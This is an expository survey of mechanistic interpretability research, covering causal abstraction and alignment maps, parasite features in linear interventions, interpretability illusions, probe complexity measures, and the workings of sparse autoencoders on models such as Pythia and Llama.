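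The fourth and fifth assumptions are mild, since an algorithm that needs more variables than the network has room for is not a serious candidate. The third can fail in language models, because the last layer of some models can't make certain tokens the top choice whatever the activations are. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. The proof depends heavily on the second assumption.

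### How the proof works

The comparison of pairs is small enough to show the construction. It has 16 possible inputs, numbered by reading them in binary, so 1, 1, 0, 1 is number 13 and 1, 0, 0, 0 is number 8. Suppose a network does this task perfectly and its activations can be any real numbers. The algorithm to be matched first computes B1, which is whether the first two items are alike, and then gets the answer from B1 and the last two items.

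Since the layer preserves the input, the 16 inputs produce 16 different sets of activations. The proof chooses an alignment map under which each coordinate alone identifies the input. For example, the map could turn the activations for input 13 into (13, 13) and those for input 8 into (8, 8). The first coordinate stands for B1, and the second is the spare. If the first coordinate is 13, then B1 is 1, because the first two items of input 13 are alike.

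Copying the first coordinate from the run on input 8 into the run on input 13 gives (8, 13), a pair that no input produces. This pair determines the algorithm's output. B1 comes from input 8, so it is 0, and the last two items come from input 13, where they differ, so the output is 1. The inverse map is not yet defined on (8, 13), and the proof sends the pair to activations that no input uses and from which the rest of the network outputs 1. It does the same for each of the 240 mixed pairs, matching the algorithm's output each time.

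There are always enough unused activations, even if there are infinitely many inputs. By the third assumption, at least one set of activations leads to each output. A small enough change to those activations can't overturn a strict preference, so a whole region around them leads to the same output. That region contains uncountably many points, while the inputs and interchange interventions are only countable. The construction then moves to the next layer, with the spare coordinate carrying a record of the earlier variables. Finally, Sutter and colleagues extend the map to the activations that no run reaches, so that it is invertible everywhere.

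Writing out this map requires running the algorithm on every possible swap and storing the answers. The network contributes only its correct outputs on ordinary runs and some way of producing each output. As with Putnam's rock and Aaronson's waterfall, most of the computation takes place in the map. Sutter and colleagues call the construction "a form of extreme overfitting" and add that the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map could be learned from limited data or would work on inputs outside that data.

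Even so, the result is stronger than Putnam's, because the map in Theorem 1 covers every input and every swap between inputs, not just a single run. Geiger and colleagues think the theorem makes implementation trivial on their own account and "plausibly" on all earlier causal accounts. That seems too broad, because Chalmers's combinatorial state automata require a separate physical region for each component, whereas each coordinate in the map depends on a whole layer. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to his account, but his account also excludes most algorithms that researchers have found in trained networks.

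### Finite precision

Sutter and colleagues prove the second assumption only for transformers with random initial weights, and their proof ignores rounding. Two inputs can produce the same activations only if some weight has exactly the value that cancels the difference between them, and a weight drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of taking any one given value. On a computer, a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so the probability is no longer zero, though it should be very small when thousands of activations would all have to match. The proof also doesn't cover the changes that training makes to the weights.

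Training might also make a network's layers less informative, since the task doesn't require distinguishing inputs that have the same correct answer. Sutter and colleagues looked for collisions in a small trained perceptron, a simple network in which each layer feeds the next. They found none among 1,280,000 random inputs, nor when they repeated the test with ten random seeds. But the closest inputs in these samples went from an average of 0.085 apart before processing to only 0.0003 apart in the third layer. Inputs with different correct answers stayed at least 0.09 apart on average. The network had moved inputs with the same correct answer closer together. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so rounding to that format could merge the closest pairs.

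The assumption is false for recurrent networks when the text is long enough, as the limit of about 4,200 tokens showed. But counting states doesn't rule it out for transformers, because their store grows with the text.

The proof requires more than this, because each coordinate must identify the entire input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 2.5 billion texts of two tokens, far more than one 16-bit coordinate can distinguish, so the construction as written fails on a real machine for texts of that length. Reserving a large block of coordinates for each variable could repair it, but one would then have to show that enough unused activations remain. The original proof can rely on there being infinitely many real numbers. The theorem is about idealised networks, and experiments would have to show whether real ones can be matched as freely.

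A layer can also lose information and still match the algorithm. The pair (D1, D2) has only four values for sixteen inputs, but B1 and B2 can still be recovered from it. If a layer kept only the final answer, no alignment map could recover B1 from it. A match therefore carries some information, because it can fail when a layer has discarded what the algorithm needs.

### Experiments on small networks

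Sutter and colleagues first tested a version of the comparison task called *hierarchical equality*, in which each of the four items is a group of four numbers. They trained a perceptron with three layers of 16 units on about a million examples, and it answered more than 99 per cent of new cases correctly.

They then tried to match it to three algorithms. One computes both equalities and compares them. Another computes only the left-hand equality before the final step. The third, "identity of first argument", copies the first group of numbers into a variable and computes everything else in the final step. All three are correct, so if the perceptron meets the assumptions, the theorem implies a perfect match exists for each.

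For each algorithm they used three types of alignment map. The simplest picked out individual units, and another was a linear map that performed a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The most flexible was a *reversible residual network*, a neural network whose steps can all be undone exactly. In the main comparison this map had ten layers, more than the perceptron it was supposed to interpret.

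Picking out individual units generally gave the worst scores. Linear maps did well on the two algorithms that use equalities, except in the third layer, where their accuracy fell substantially. A researcher using only linear maps could conclude that the network computes the equalities early and no longer uses them by the third layer. The non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, so their results don't support that conclusion.

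The non-linear maps also reached over 80 per cent on an untrained perceptron with random weights. This was the best of five runs for the algorithm with both equalities, at the first layer. As the perceptron trained, simpler and simpler maps achieved high scores.

For "identity of first argument", accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every type of map, which is no better than guessing between two answers. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues checked the non-linear map's accuracy on its own training data. It was more than 99 per cent with 1,000 training swaps but never above 55 per cent with 1,280,000. They infer that a suitable map exists but is too complicated for a reversible network of that size to learn. Learned maps can therefore still distinguish between algorithms to some extent, but the result depends on the size of the map, and a larger map might match the network to an algorithm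 when a smaller one fails.

A more telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. Each input was three pairs of items, and the correct answer was "yes" if the items matched in the middle pair and in at least one other pair. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, then whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Another checks whether the middle pair matches, then whether the first or last pair matches, and answers "yes" if both checks succeed. The two algorithms agree on every input because "and" distributes over "or", just as multiplication distributes over addition in ab + bc = b(a + c).

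Sutter and colleagues trained one perceptron to hold the intermediate values of the "or" version in particular units of its second layer, and another to hold those of the "and" version. Linear maps applied from the second layer on gave a perfect score for the algorithm built into each network. For the other algorithm, they gave about 75 per cent in the "or" network and about 65 per cent in the "and" network. Non-linear maps gave perfect or nearly perfect scores for both algorithms in both networks, so they could not show which intermediate values each network had been trained to hold.

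### Language models that cannot do the task

The larger experiments used *indirect object identification*. A model reads a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and must continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the algorithm outputs the second name; otherwise it outputs the first. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter replaces this variable's value with its value from another text, so the correct answer changes if the giver is named first in one text and second in the other.

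They applied this to the middle layer of Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They used half of the layer's coordinates for the variable and trained the maps on a million interventions. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of all four sizes, and did so perfectly when the models still had their random initial weights. Scores were lower for the two smallest models after full training, perhaps because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

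The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage before and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

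A failure to find a match is weak evidence that none exists. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other training runs of the 410-million model, they found no match for one model that had learned the task, and they suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough. For the untrained 31-million model, the map's training error stayed level between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly, so someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the algorithm didn't fit.

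Theorem 1 assumes that the network does the task, so it does not predict these results for untrained and failing models. Strictly, the algorithm cannot be a causal abstraction of a model that fails the task, because the definition requires both to give the same outputs when nobody intervenes. The theorem also does not guarantee that a map trained on some swaps will succeed on others. These maps did succeed on unseen sentences, although the untrained model's match failed when the names were new as well.

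The perfect scores are possible because interchange intervention accuracy counts only runs that contain a swap. In an ordinary run, the alignment map and its inverse cancel out, and an untrained model gives its usual poor answer. A swap produces new coordinates, which the inverse map can send to activations that make even random later layers produce the right name. The later layers only pass on the answer, because the map has learned to do the task.

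A defender of causal abstraction can reasonably blame the score rather than the relation itself. Requiring the model to give the right answers without swaps would exclude the untrained models and the two smallest trained ones. But it would not exclude the perceptrons trained on three pairs of items, which answered more than 99.9 per cent of ordinary cases correctly and still matched both algorithms.

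### An empty notion or a minimal one

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is "vacuous" without an assumption about how networks encode information. A powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network, and nobody had established how powerful a probe should be. Researchers therefore turned to interventions, which seemed to show what the network uses. But the choice of alignment map raises the same problem, since a more complex map gives a better match and no principle determines how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss features that the network encodes in other ways, but every algorithm fits if all maps are allowed.

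Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep the unrestricted notion as a minimal definition of implementation. On their view, a causal explanation should support control and show what would happen if things were different. Any alignment map that satisfies the definition does both, because it specifies what to change in the network to get each effect that the algorithm predicts. It also lets someone change one variable without disturbing the others. They compare Theorem 1 to control theory results showing that any system that behaves in a certain way must contain a corresponding internal structure. Researchers usually welcome those results, so Theorem 1 could also count as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm.

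The recipe gives less control than this suggests, because a person following it must already know the algorithm's answer for every swap and have activations that produce each answer. Someone with both could set the activations directly and ignore the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues also find the experiments somewhat reassuring, because they consider the required interventions strikingly hard to find, even with reversible networks of many layers. That is true of "identity of first argument", but the maps for the other algorithms and for the language models were usually easy enough to learn.

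They concede that an implementation in this minimal sense may explain very little. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces are related in the same way, and psychologists propose that she follows the B circuit's algorithm. They would then expect her to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too, since she only has to judge sameness for a new kind of item. A match built from a list of shapes and faces would give them no reason to expect this, because the list has no entry for arrows.

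The two papers therefore disagree more about what "implements" should mean than about networks. Sutter and colleagues want it to identify the method that a network actually uses, and Theorem 1 shows that unrestricted matching can't identify that method. Geiger and colleagues want a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's explanatory aims, though they let which implementations matter depend on those aims.

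Many philosophers hold that an internal item gets its content at least partly from its causal role. If every match between a network and an algorithm establishes such a role, then each perceptron trained on three pairs of items represents "first or last pair equal" and also "first and middle pairs both equal", along with the intermediate variables of every other algorithm that fits. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose constraints on matching may admit too many claims about representation. A realist who wants to say that a network has one of these features but not another has to restrict which maps can be used for matching.

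Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly. They are inclined to think the 410-million-parameter model does, because the linear maps' scores rose with the model's own ability, but they admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task unaided, which suggests that they too were performing part of the task.

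## Why restricting the match still leaves several answers

An unrestricted alignment map can match a network to any algorithm for its task, so researchers restrict the map. The tightest common restriction requires each variable of the algorithm to match its own group of neurons. A looser one allows rotations of the activation space, and a still looser one also allows linear maps that stretch it.

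| Permitted map | What it excludes | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Variables that overlap in the same neurons | Several algorithms, and several places for the same algorithm |
| Rotations | Matches that need stretching or bending | Some links between unrelated directions |
| Invertible linear maps | Matches that need bending, such as the XNOR conversion | More of these links, including ones that rely on faint signals |
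| Any invertible map | Almost nothing, given Theorem 1's assumptions | Every algorithm for the task |

### Groups of neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the tightest restriction, using networks small enough for a computer to check every possibility. Their main example is a perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They asked whether the field's usual criteria pick out a single explanation of how the network does this.

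Researchers usually work in one of two directions. Some start from the network and look for a *circuit*, a subset of neurons and connections that still gives the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then work out what each neuron in the circuit computes. Others start from an algorithm and look for groups of neurons that respond to interchange interventions the way the algorithm's variables do.

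Méloux and colleagues searched the network for circuits that compute XOR and found 85 that did so perfectly. They interpreted each circuit by treating its neurons as logic gates, with activations above a chosen cut-off counting as 1 and those below it as 0, and they required all the gates to fit together. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each. They also searched in the other direction, starting with algorithms and looking for ways to place them in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

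The paper's more detailed results for another network of the same design show where some of the variety comes from. One of its circuits has 24 readings. In half of them a certain neuron computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and in the other half it computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. The cut-off is −0.003 for NAND and 0.321 for NOR. The neuron's activation must therefore be highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. The gate that computed "and" or "or" depending on where an observer divided the voltages had the same ambiguity. A single variable with three values would cover both readings, so the disagreement here comes from allowing only two values.

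The same network also ruled out all but four of 56 logical formulas for XOR, and those four fitted in twelve placements altogether. One of the four is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another is "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". These use the same neurons and differ only in which value of each neuron counts as 1. The other two differ from each other in the same way, and only add a repeated check that can't change the answer. A realist could reasonably say that this network uses one method under several names. But the placements also differ in which of two neurons holds "at least one input is 1", and renaming doesn't remove that difference.

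Larger networks had far more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The search skipped the densest circuits, so the true numbers of circuit readings are higher.

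Training made less difference. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. Training to a very low error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of placements for each. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

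These tasks may exaggerate the problem because they are so small. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, which allow just sixteen swaps between a pair of runs, too few to rule out very much. The decline with extra gates fits this explanation. To test whether the problem would disappear at larger scale, Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger perceptron to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone, though they had made those layers only three neurons wide so that they could search them.

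Choosing the sparsest circuit would leave fewer explanations, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different one. They also suggest that it may be a mistake to demand a single answer. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. However, this comparison fits the NAND and NOR readings of a neuron less well than it seems to, since anyone who knows the neuron's three levels can see why both readings work.

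### The linear representation hypothesis

Many neurons in larger networks respond to several unrelated things, so looking only at groups of neurons misses variables that overlap. Researchers therefore usually look for directions instead, and justify this with the linear representation hypothesis.

One argument for the hypothesis is that training should favour directions wherever many later units need the same property. A unit in the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so a single unit can tell singular from plural subjects in one step if they lie at opposite ends of one direction. If the network stored grammatical number along a curve, or in whether two activations agree, later layers would need extra steps to use it.

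Experiments also support the hypothesis. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig took the list of numbers that a network had learned for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". The nearest word to the result, excluding the three they had started with, was "queen". This suggests that the network represented the difference between male and female in roughly the same way for royalty as for people in general. Hao and Linzen's success in shifting BERT's verbs along certain directions is further evidence. So are the results from the perceptrons trained on three pairs of items, where linear maps scored perfectly only for the algorithm that the researchers had built in.

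The hypothesis probably isn't true of every feature. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence encoded an item's position in the size of their activations, not the direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which the hypothesis covers only because it allows flat subspaces as well as single directions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the restriction to linear maps doesn't reliably exclude false matches. If it did, it would be useful even if it missed some true ones.

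### Parasite features

A *parasite feature* is a false match that joins two unrelated directions. One separates the inputs into groups, and the other changes the output when someone pushes the activations along it. The alignment map turns a difference along the first direction into a push along the second.

Sutter and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd rule for English, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule. Suppose someone adds a neuron to one of the model's layers, and the neuron's value is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the verb or anything else the model outputs.

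Some made-up numbers show how a map can exploit this neuron. Let g be the neuron's value and n the position along the direction that controls the verb, where "are" is the more probable verb if n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so n is negative for each, say −0.3. Apart from a scale factor, a 45-degree rotation replaces g and n with g + n and n − g.

| Sentence | g | n | g + n | n − g | Verb |
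|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 0.7 | is |
| Woman | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −1.3 | is |
| Man, with g + n copied from "woman" | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | are |

The two sentences differed only in g. The experimenter copied g + n and held n − g fixed, so half of that difference moved into n when the map converted the coordinates back. As a result, the swap seems to show that a feminine subject makes the verb plural.

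A rotation can do this only if the separating signal is strong. If g were −0.1 in one sentence and 0.1 in the other, the same swap would raise n by only 0.1, to −0.2, and the verb would stay singular. Linear maps that also stretch the space don't have this limit. For example, a map could use g and n − 5g as its coordinates. Copying g from the woman sentence would then raise g by 0.2, and holding n − 5g fixed would raise n by 1, to 0.7.

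In general, if h_b holds the activations of the run that the experimenter alters and h_s those of the run that supplies the new value, swapping one coordinate of a linear map gives

h_new = h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w,

where r is the direction the map reads from, w is the direction it writes to, and ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ measures how far apart the two runs are along r. In a rotation r and w are the same direction. In other linear maps they need only satisfy ⟨r, w⟩ = 1, so w can include as large a push along an unrelated direction as the experimenter likes. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form two separate clusters along one direction, another direction controls the output, and the clusters are tight enough that swaps within a cluster don't change the output by accident. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, which include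 a wide enough gap between the clusters.

They conclude that, under these conditions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This also assumes that the network already does the task. If an experimenter swaps a value between two sentences about women, the absurd rule predicts "are", but the model still gives "is" because nothing crosses between clusters. The proof shows only that such swaps leave the output unchanged. A researcher can therefore reject the gender example by checking the model without any swaps, as with the untrained models that matched an algorithm they couldn't perform. That check doesn't help when the model does the task by some other method.

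### Agreement and addition experiments

Real models don't need an added neuron, because some direction usually already separates masculine from feminine subjects. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the absurd rule on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. They compared rotations with maps that also stretch two of the rotated coordinates, which adds only three adjustable numbers.

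In Pythia-1b, rotations had some effect on the verb and the more flexible maps had a stronger one. The results for two other models show that both kinds of map can link gender to number. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5b, a rotation made the intended kind of verb about 8 times more probable relative to the other kind, and the flexible map about 17 times. In GPT2-medium the figures were about 13 and 12, so the extra flexibility made no difference. By comparison, a map for real number agreement in Pythia-1b reached about 74. (Sutter and colleagues report the logarithms of these ratios.)

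That match is unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would propose that a model makes verbs agree with gender. Their other main experiment concerns an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. To add two-digit numbers, a model might add the ones, add the tens, and keep a separate variable for whether to carry. Adding 27 and 64 needs a carry, while adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If the model uses this algorithm, replacing the carry variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8b answers more than 99 per cent of these sums correctly, but researchers hadn't been able to match the carry variable to it with rotations. The match worked with the map that has three more adjustable numbers.

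Sutter and colleagues then checked whether the model used the directions they had found with the map. They moved the model's activations to points across the plane of the two stretched coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the other diagonal, and the ordinary sums all lay in a region where it didn't change. When they repeated this for number agreement, singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produced the matching verb.

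They also removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, whereas removing random planes left it at an average of 99.12 per cent, with a spread of 0.13. The drop is tiny but somewhat larger than chance would suggest, and a model can sometimes make up for a missing part, so this result isn't conclusive.

A carry adds ten to the answer. In their most persuasive test, Sutter and colleagues trained maps of the same kind to make the same swap change the answer by one, by two, and so on up to nine. Every one of these maps succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time. The model can hardly have a variable for each of these effects, so the success with ten is poor evidence that it has one for carrying. It may still have a carry variable in some other form, and the researchers leave open the possibility that the model represents it non-linearly.

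### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a narrower form of the problem in 2023 and called it an *interpretability illusion*. In their case too, a swap works by combining two directions. One separates the inputs but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The other, called dormant, would change the output if it varied, but it stays the same across ordinary inputs. Swapping along a direction halfway between them activates the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues argued that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism because it relies on a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

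Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using an inert direction isn't a fault in itself. Suppose one layer stores number by raising two activations together, and the next layer reads only one of them. The direction that stores number then points partly along an activation that has no further effect, but swapping along that direction still changes what the network stores and uses. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that explanations found by distributed alignment search remain useful if they predict and control the model's behaviour, whatever pathway the swap takes.

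Wu and colleagues seem right that inert directions are often harmless, since two layers will rarely use exactly the same directions. But their reply doesn't cover parasite features, which don't require an inert or dormant direction. The direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects may be used elsewhere in the model, for example to choose between "he" and "she", and the direction that controls the verb is active whenever subjects differ in number. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusions as a special case, and attribute the problem to combining directions that the model processes independently. They admit that independence is hard to define inside a network. They can appeal to English grammar in the gender example, but nobody has a similar guide to how a language model should add.

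The carry map lets someone change an answer by ten, but the maps that changed it by three or by seven were about as good, so calling the first map "carry" gives the user no more control. This also weakens the argument from usefulness. A purpose-relative view could therefore reject the match without deciding whether the model really carries.

### Control tasks and description length

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to check whether a powerful probe has learned a property itself rather than read it from the network. For a probe that reads parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict that label. The network can't have represented these labels, so a probe that predicts them well is memorising. They recommended choosing probes with a large gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control,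 and found that more powerful probes could do equally well on parts of speech with a much smaller gap. The attempts to make a carry change the answer by three or seven serve as a control task for alignment maps.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) proposed measuring description length instead of accuracy. For example, a sender might transmit the labels "singular" and "plural" for 1,000 sentences to someone who already has the activations. Without a probe, this takes 1,000 bits. If both sides train a probe as the labels arrive, each new label takes fewer bits as the probe improves. If the first 100 labels take about one bit each and the probe then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, each remaining label takes about 0.0145 bits and the whole message takes about 113. Random labels would take close to the full 1,000. A complicated probe usually needs more examples before it predicts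 well, which lengthens the message, so the measure doesn't need a separate penalty for complexity.

In the same year, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued for reporting how a probe's accuracy changes with its complexity, rather than choosing a single probe. The 2025 experiments with Theorem 1 showed a similar relationship for alignment maps, with the simpler maps matching the larger Pythia model only later in its training. So the complexity needed for a match gives some information about the model, even though the highest achievable score doesn't.

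But anyone choosing between two algorithms has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. If a linear map scores 85 per cent for one algorithm and a two-layer map scores 97 per cent for another, it isn't clear which match is better. There is also no neutral way to measure complexity. Researchers count rotations as simple and the XNOR conversion that matched the two circuits for comparing pairs as complex. Yet the conversion takes one short instruction, while a rotation of 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million adjustable angles, although most of them don't affect which direction goes with a given variable.

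Description length measures both the map and its errors in bits, so they can be added directly. But which map gives the shorter total depends on the amount of data. Suppose a more complicated map takes 10,000 extra bits to describe and saves 0.01 bits on each swap. After a thousand swaps it has saved only ten bits, so the simpler map gives the shorter total. The more complicated map makes up the difference only after a million swaps. The experimenter chooses how many swaps to run, and nothing about the network determines the right number.

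A penalty also assumes that the correct match is simple. Training rewards networks for doing their tasks, and doesn't directly reward them for storing variables in a form that suits a researcher's map. A heavy penalty would exclude the correct description of the recurrent networks that recorded position by size, but a light one would have allowed the parasitic carry, which required only three more adjustable numbers than a rotation. Aaronson's requirement that the map be too weak to do the task itself doesn't determine how heavy the penalty should be, because deciding whether two digits add up to more than nine takes hardly any computation.

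### When a block of coordinates keeps its meaning

Some differences between descriptions are harmless. A network may store one concept in several coordinates, and two training runs may arrange those coordinates differently. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider networks already divided into blocks of coordinates, where each concept of the algorithm depends on one block. They prove that one can convert the coordinates within each block in any reversible way, or move coordinates to new positions while keeping track of their blocks, and still preserve every match of this type. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such match.

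Their example of a harmful change is the redescription of the two-switch counter. Replacing A and B with A and Q, where Q is 1 when the switches differ, mixes two blocks. In the original description, an experimenter can set B to 1 whatever A is, but in the new one the same action sets Q to the opposite of A, so it no longer gives one part a fixed value.

A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular match. Suppose four cells hold x1 to x4, and one concept is whether x1 and x2 differ. Flipping both x1 and x2 whenever x3 is 1 mixes the blocks but doesn't change whether x1 and x2 differ.

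Statisticians call blocks *identifiable* if every model that fits the data must recover the same blocks, up to harmless changes. Existing theorems guarantee this under special assumptions, for example that the blocks vary independently, or that each block contributes separately to the data and the contributions add up. Zaghw and colleagues tested the second case with small networks that compress artificial data and then rebuild it. They trained a reference network and ten others, and kept the reference and the four others that rebuilt the data accurately. They then changed one concept in the reference network and transferred the change to the other four. The transferred edits had errors of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 for the reference network's own edits.

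The experiment supports the theory under the conditions the theory assumes, since the networks had the same additive structure as the data. Nobody has shown that the activations of a language model meet such conditions. The theorem also starts from a given division into blocks. Someone who began with A and Q would get the same guarantee for those two cells, and under the theorem a change to A and B would mix them. The result therefore establishes which descriptions are equivalent, but not which of the non-equivalent ones to start from.

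### When two networks share an interpretation

It may be easier to decide whether two networks work the same way than to say how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They estimate this by altering parts of a network that don't matter to the task, which gives new versions with the same interpretation. They then check whether a new version's activations are closer to those of the network it came from than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if the original is consistently closer, and 1 if either network is equally likely to be closer, so that the two networks' versions can't be told apart.

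To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms by hand for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built a transformer for each algorithm and made 100 versions of each, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Versions of the same algorithm scored high with each other. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting ones, so the scores reflected how similar the algorithms were as well as whether they were identical.

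Sun and Toneva also tried the method on continuing sentences like "Kristi gave it to", where earlier studies had reported one circuit for GPT-2 models and another for Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies but doesn't check them independently, because Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which parts of each model didn't matter. If several circuits fit a model equally well, as in the XOR networks, choosing a different circuit could produce different versions and perhaps a different score.

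The method also depends on the level of description. If we treat a network as a single box, all networks with the same outputs share an interpretation. If we make every neuron a separate variable and allow only one way of matching them, a network shares an interpretation only with itself. Sun and Toneva argue that a definition with no fixed level would be useless, and they include the level in their definition of an interpretation. Their similarity score also measures how well a linear conversion turns one network's activations into the other's, so it relies on the assumption behind linear maps. The score can still give useful evidence in one direction. If two networks have the same outputs but score near 0, they differ internally in some way that a description of the task alone would miss.

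### Metrics on systems whose structure is known

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a trained network, so they can't tell how often their measures are wrong. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed the value of testing methods on a system that is already understood in 2017, when they applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor and failed to recover its organisation. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, applied this kind of test to measures of explanation. They assembled ten simulated systems, each with an explanation that experts agree on, and specified by hand which detailed variables correspond to each part of the explanation. They then damaged either the system or the explanation and checked which of more than thirty measures detected the damage.

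Measures that compare only outputs, or that assess what information the internal states contain, were unreliable. The only measures that consistently distinguished valid explanations from damaged ones were those that intervened on the system, including the parts the explanation leaves out. An explanation that omits a part implies that the part makes no difference, and most existing measures don't test this. Méloux and colleagues introduced a measure that does, the *causal abstraction error*, which compares the system with its explanation after interventions on both included and omitted parts. It passed every test, in some cases with as few as 30 sampled interventions. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy is weaker evidence, because a network can produce the predicted output through a different computation.

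The check on omitted parts would expose the flaw in the gender example even without the model's ordinary answers. The map in that example assigned g + n to gender and left out n − g. If an experimenter copies n − g from the man sentence into the woman sentence, n rises from −0.3 to 0.7 and the verb changes to "are". The omitted coordinate, which should make no difference, therefore affects the verb as much as the one that supposedly represents gender.

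The same check would be harder to apply to a real language model. The benchmark fixes in advance which part of the explanation, if any, each detailed variable belongs to, so it doesn't test what happens when someone trains the map to score well. A language model also has thousands of coordinates that the explanation omits, and many of them legitimately affect the next word. A researcher would have to decide which changes to those coordinates should leave the verb unchanged, and that depends on which sentences the explanation is supposed to cover.

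## Whether sparse autoencoders find features or impose them

An alignment map tests an algorithm that a researcher has already proposed. For most of what a language model does, nobody has an algorithm to propose, so researchers often start by training another network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to divide up the activations. The autoencoder produces a long list of candidate features, which people or other models then label based on the texts that activate each one. Many of the labels fit very well, but a good fit doesn't show that the feature was in the model before the autoencoder was trained.

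### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders rely on the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that a layer represents far more features than it has activations. It can do so if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at a time. For example, each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, passes on 2,304 activations per token but might represent tens of thousands of features.

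The autoencoder takes the list of activations x at one token. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This gives a much longer list, f, in which most entries should be zero. Each entry is called a *latent*, and each latent has a direction in the space of activations. The directions together make up the dictionary. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results (usually with another constant) to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training on millions of tokens adjusts both halves to reduce the loss

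‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the latents, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Engineers keep every direction at length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token, setting the rest to zero.

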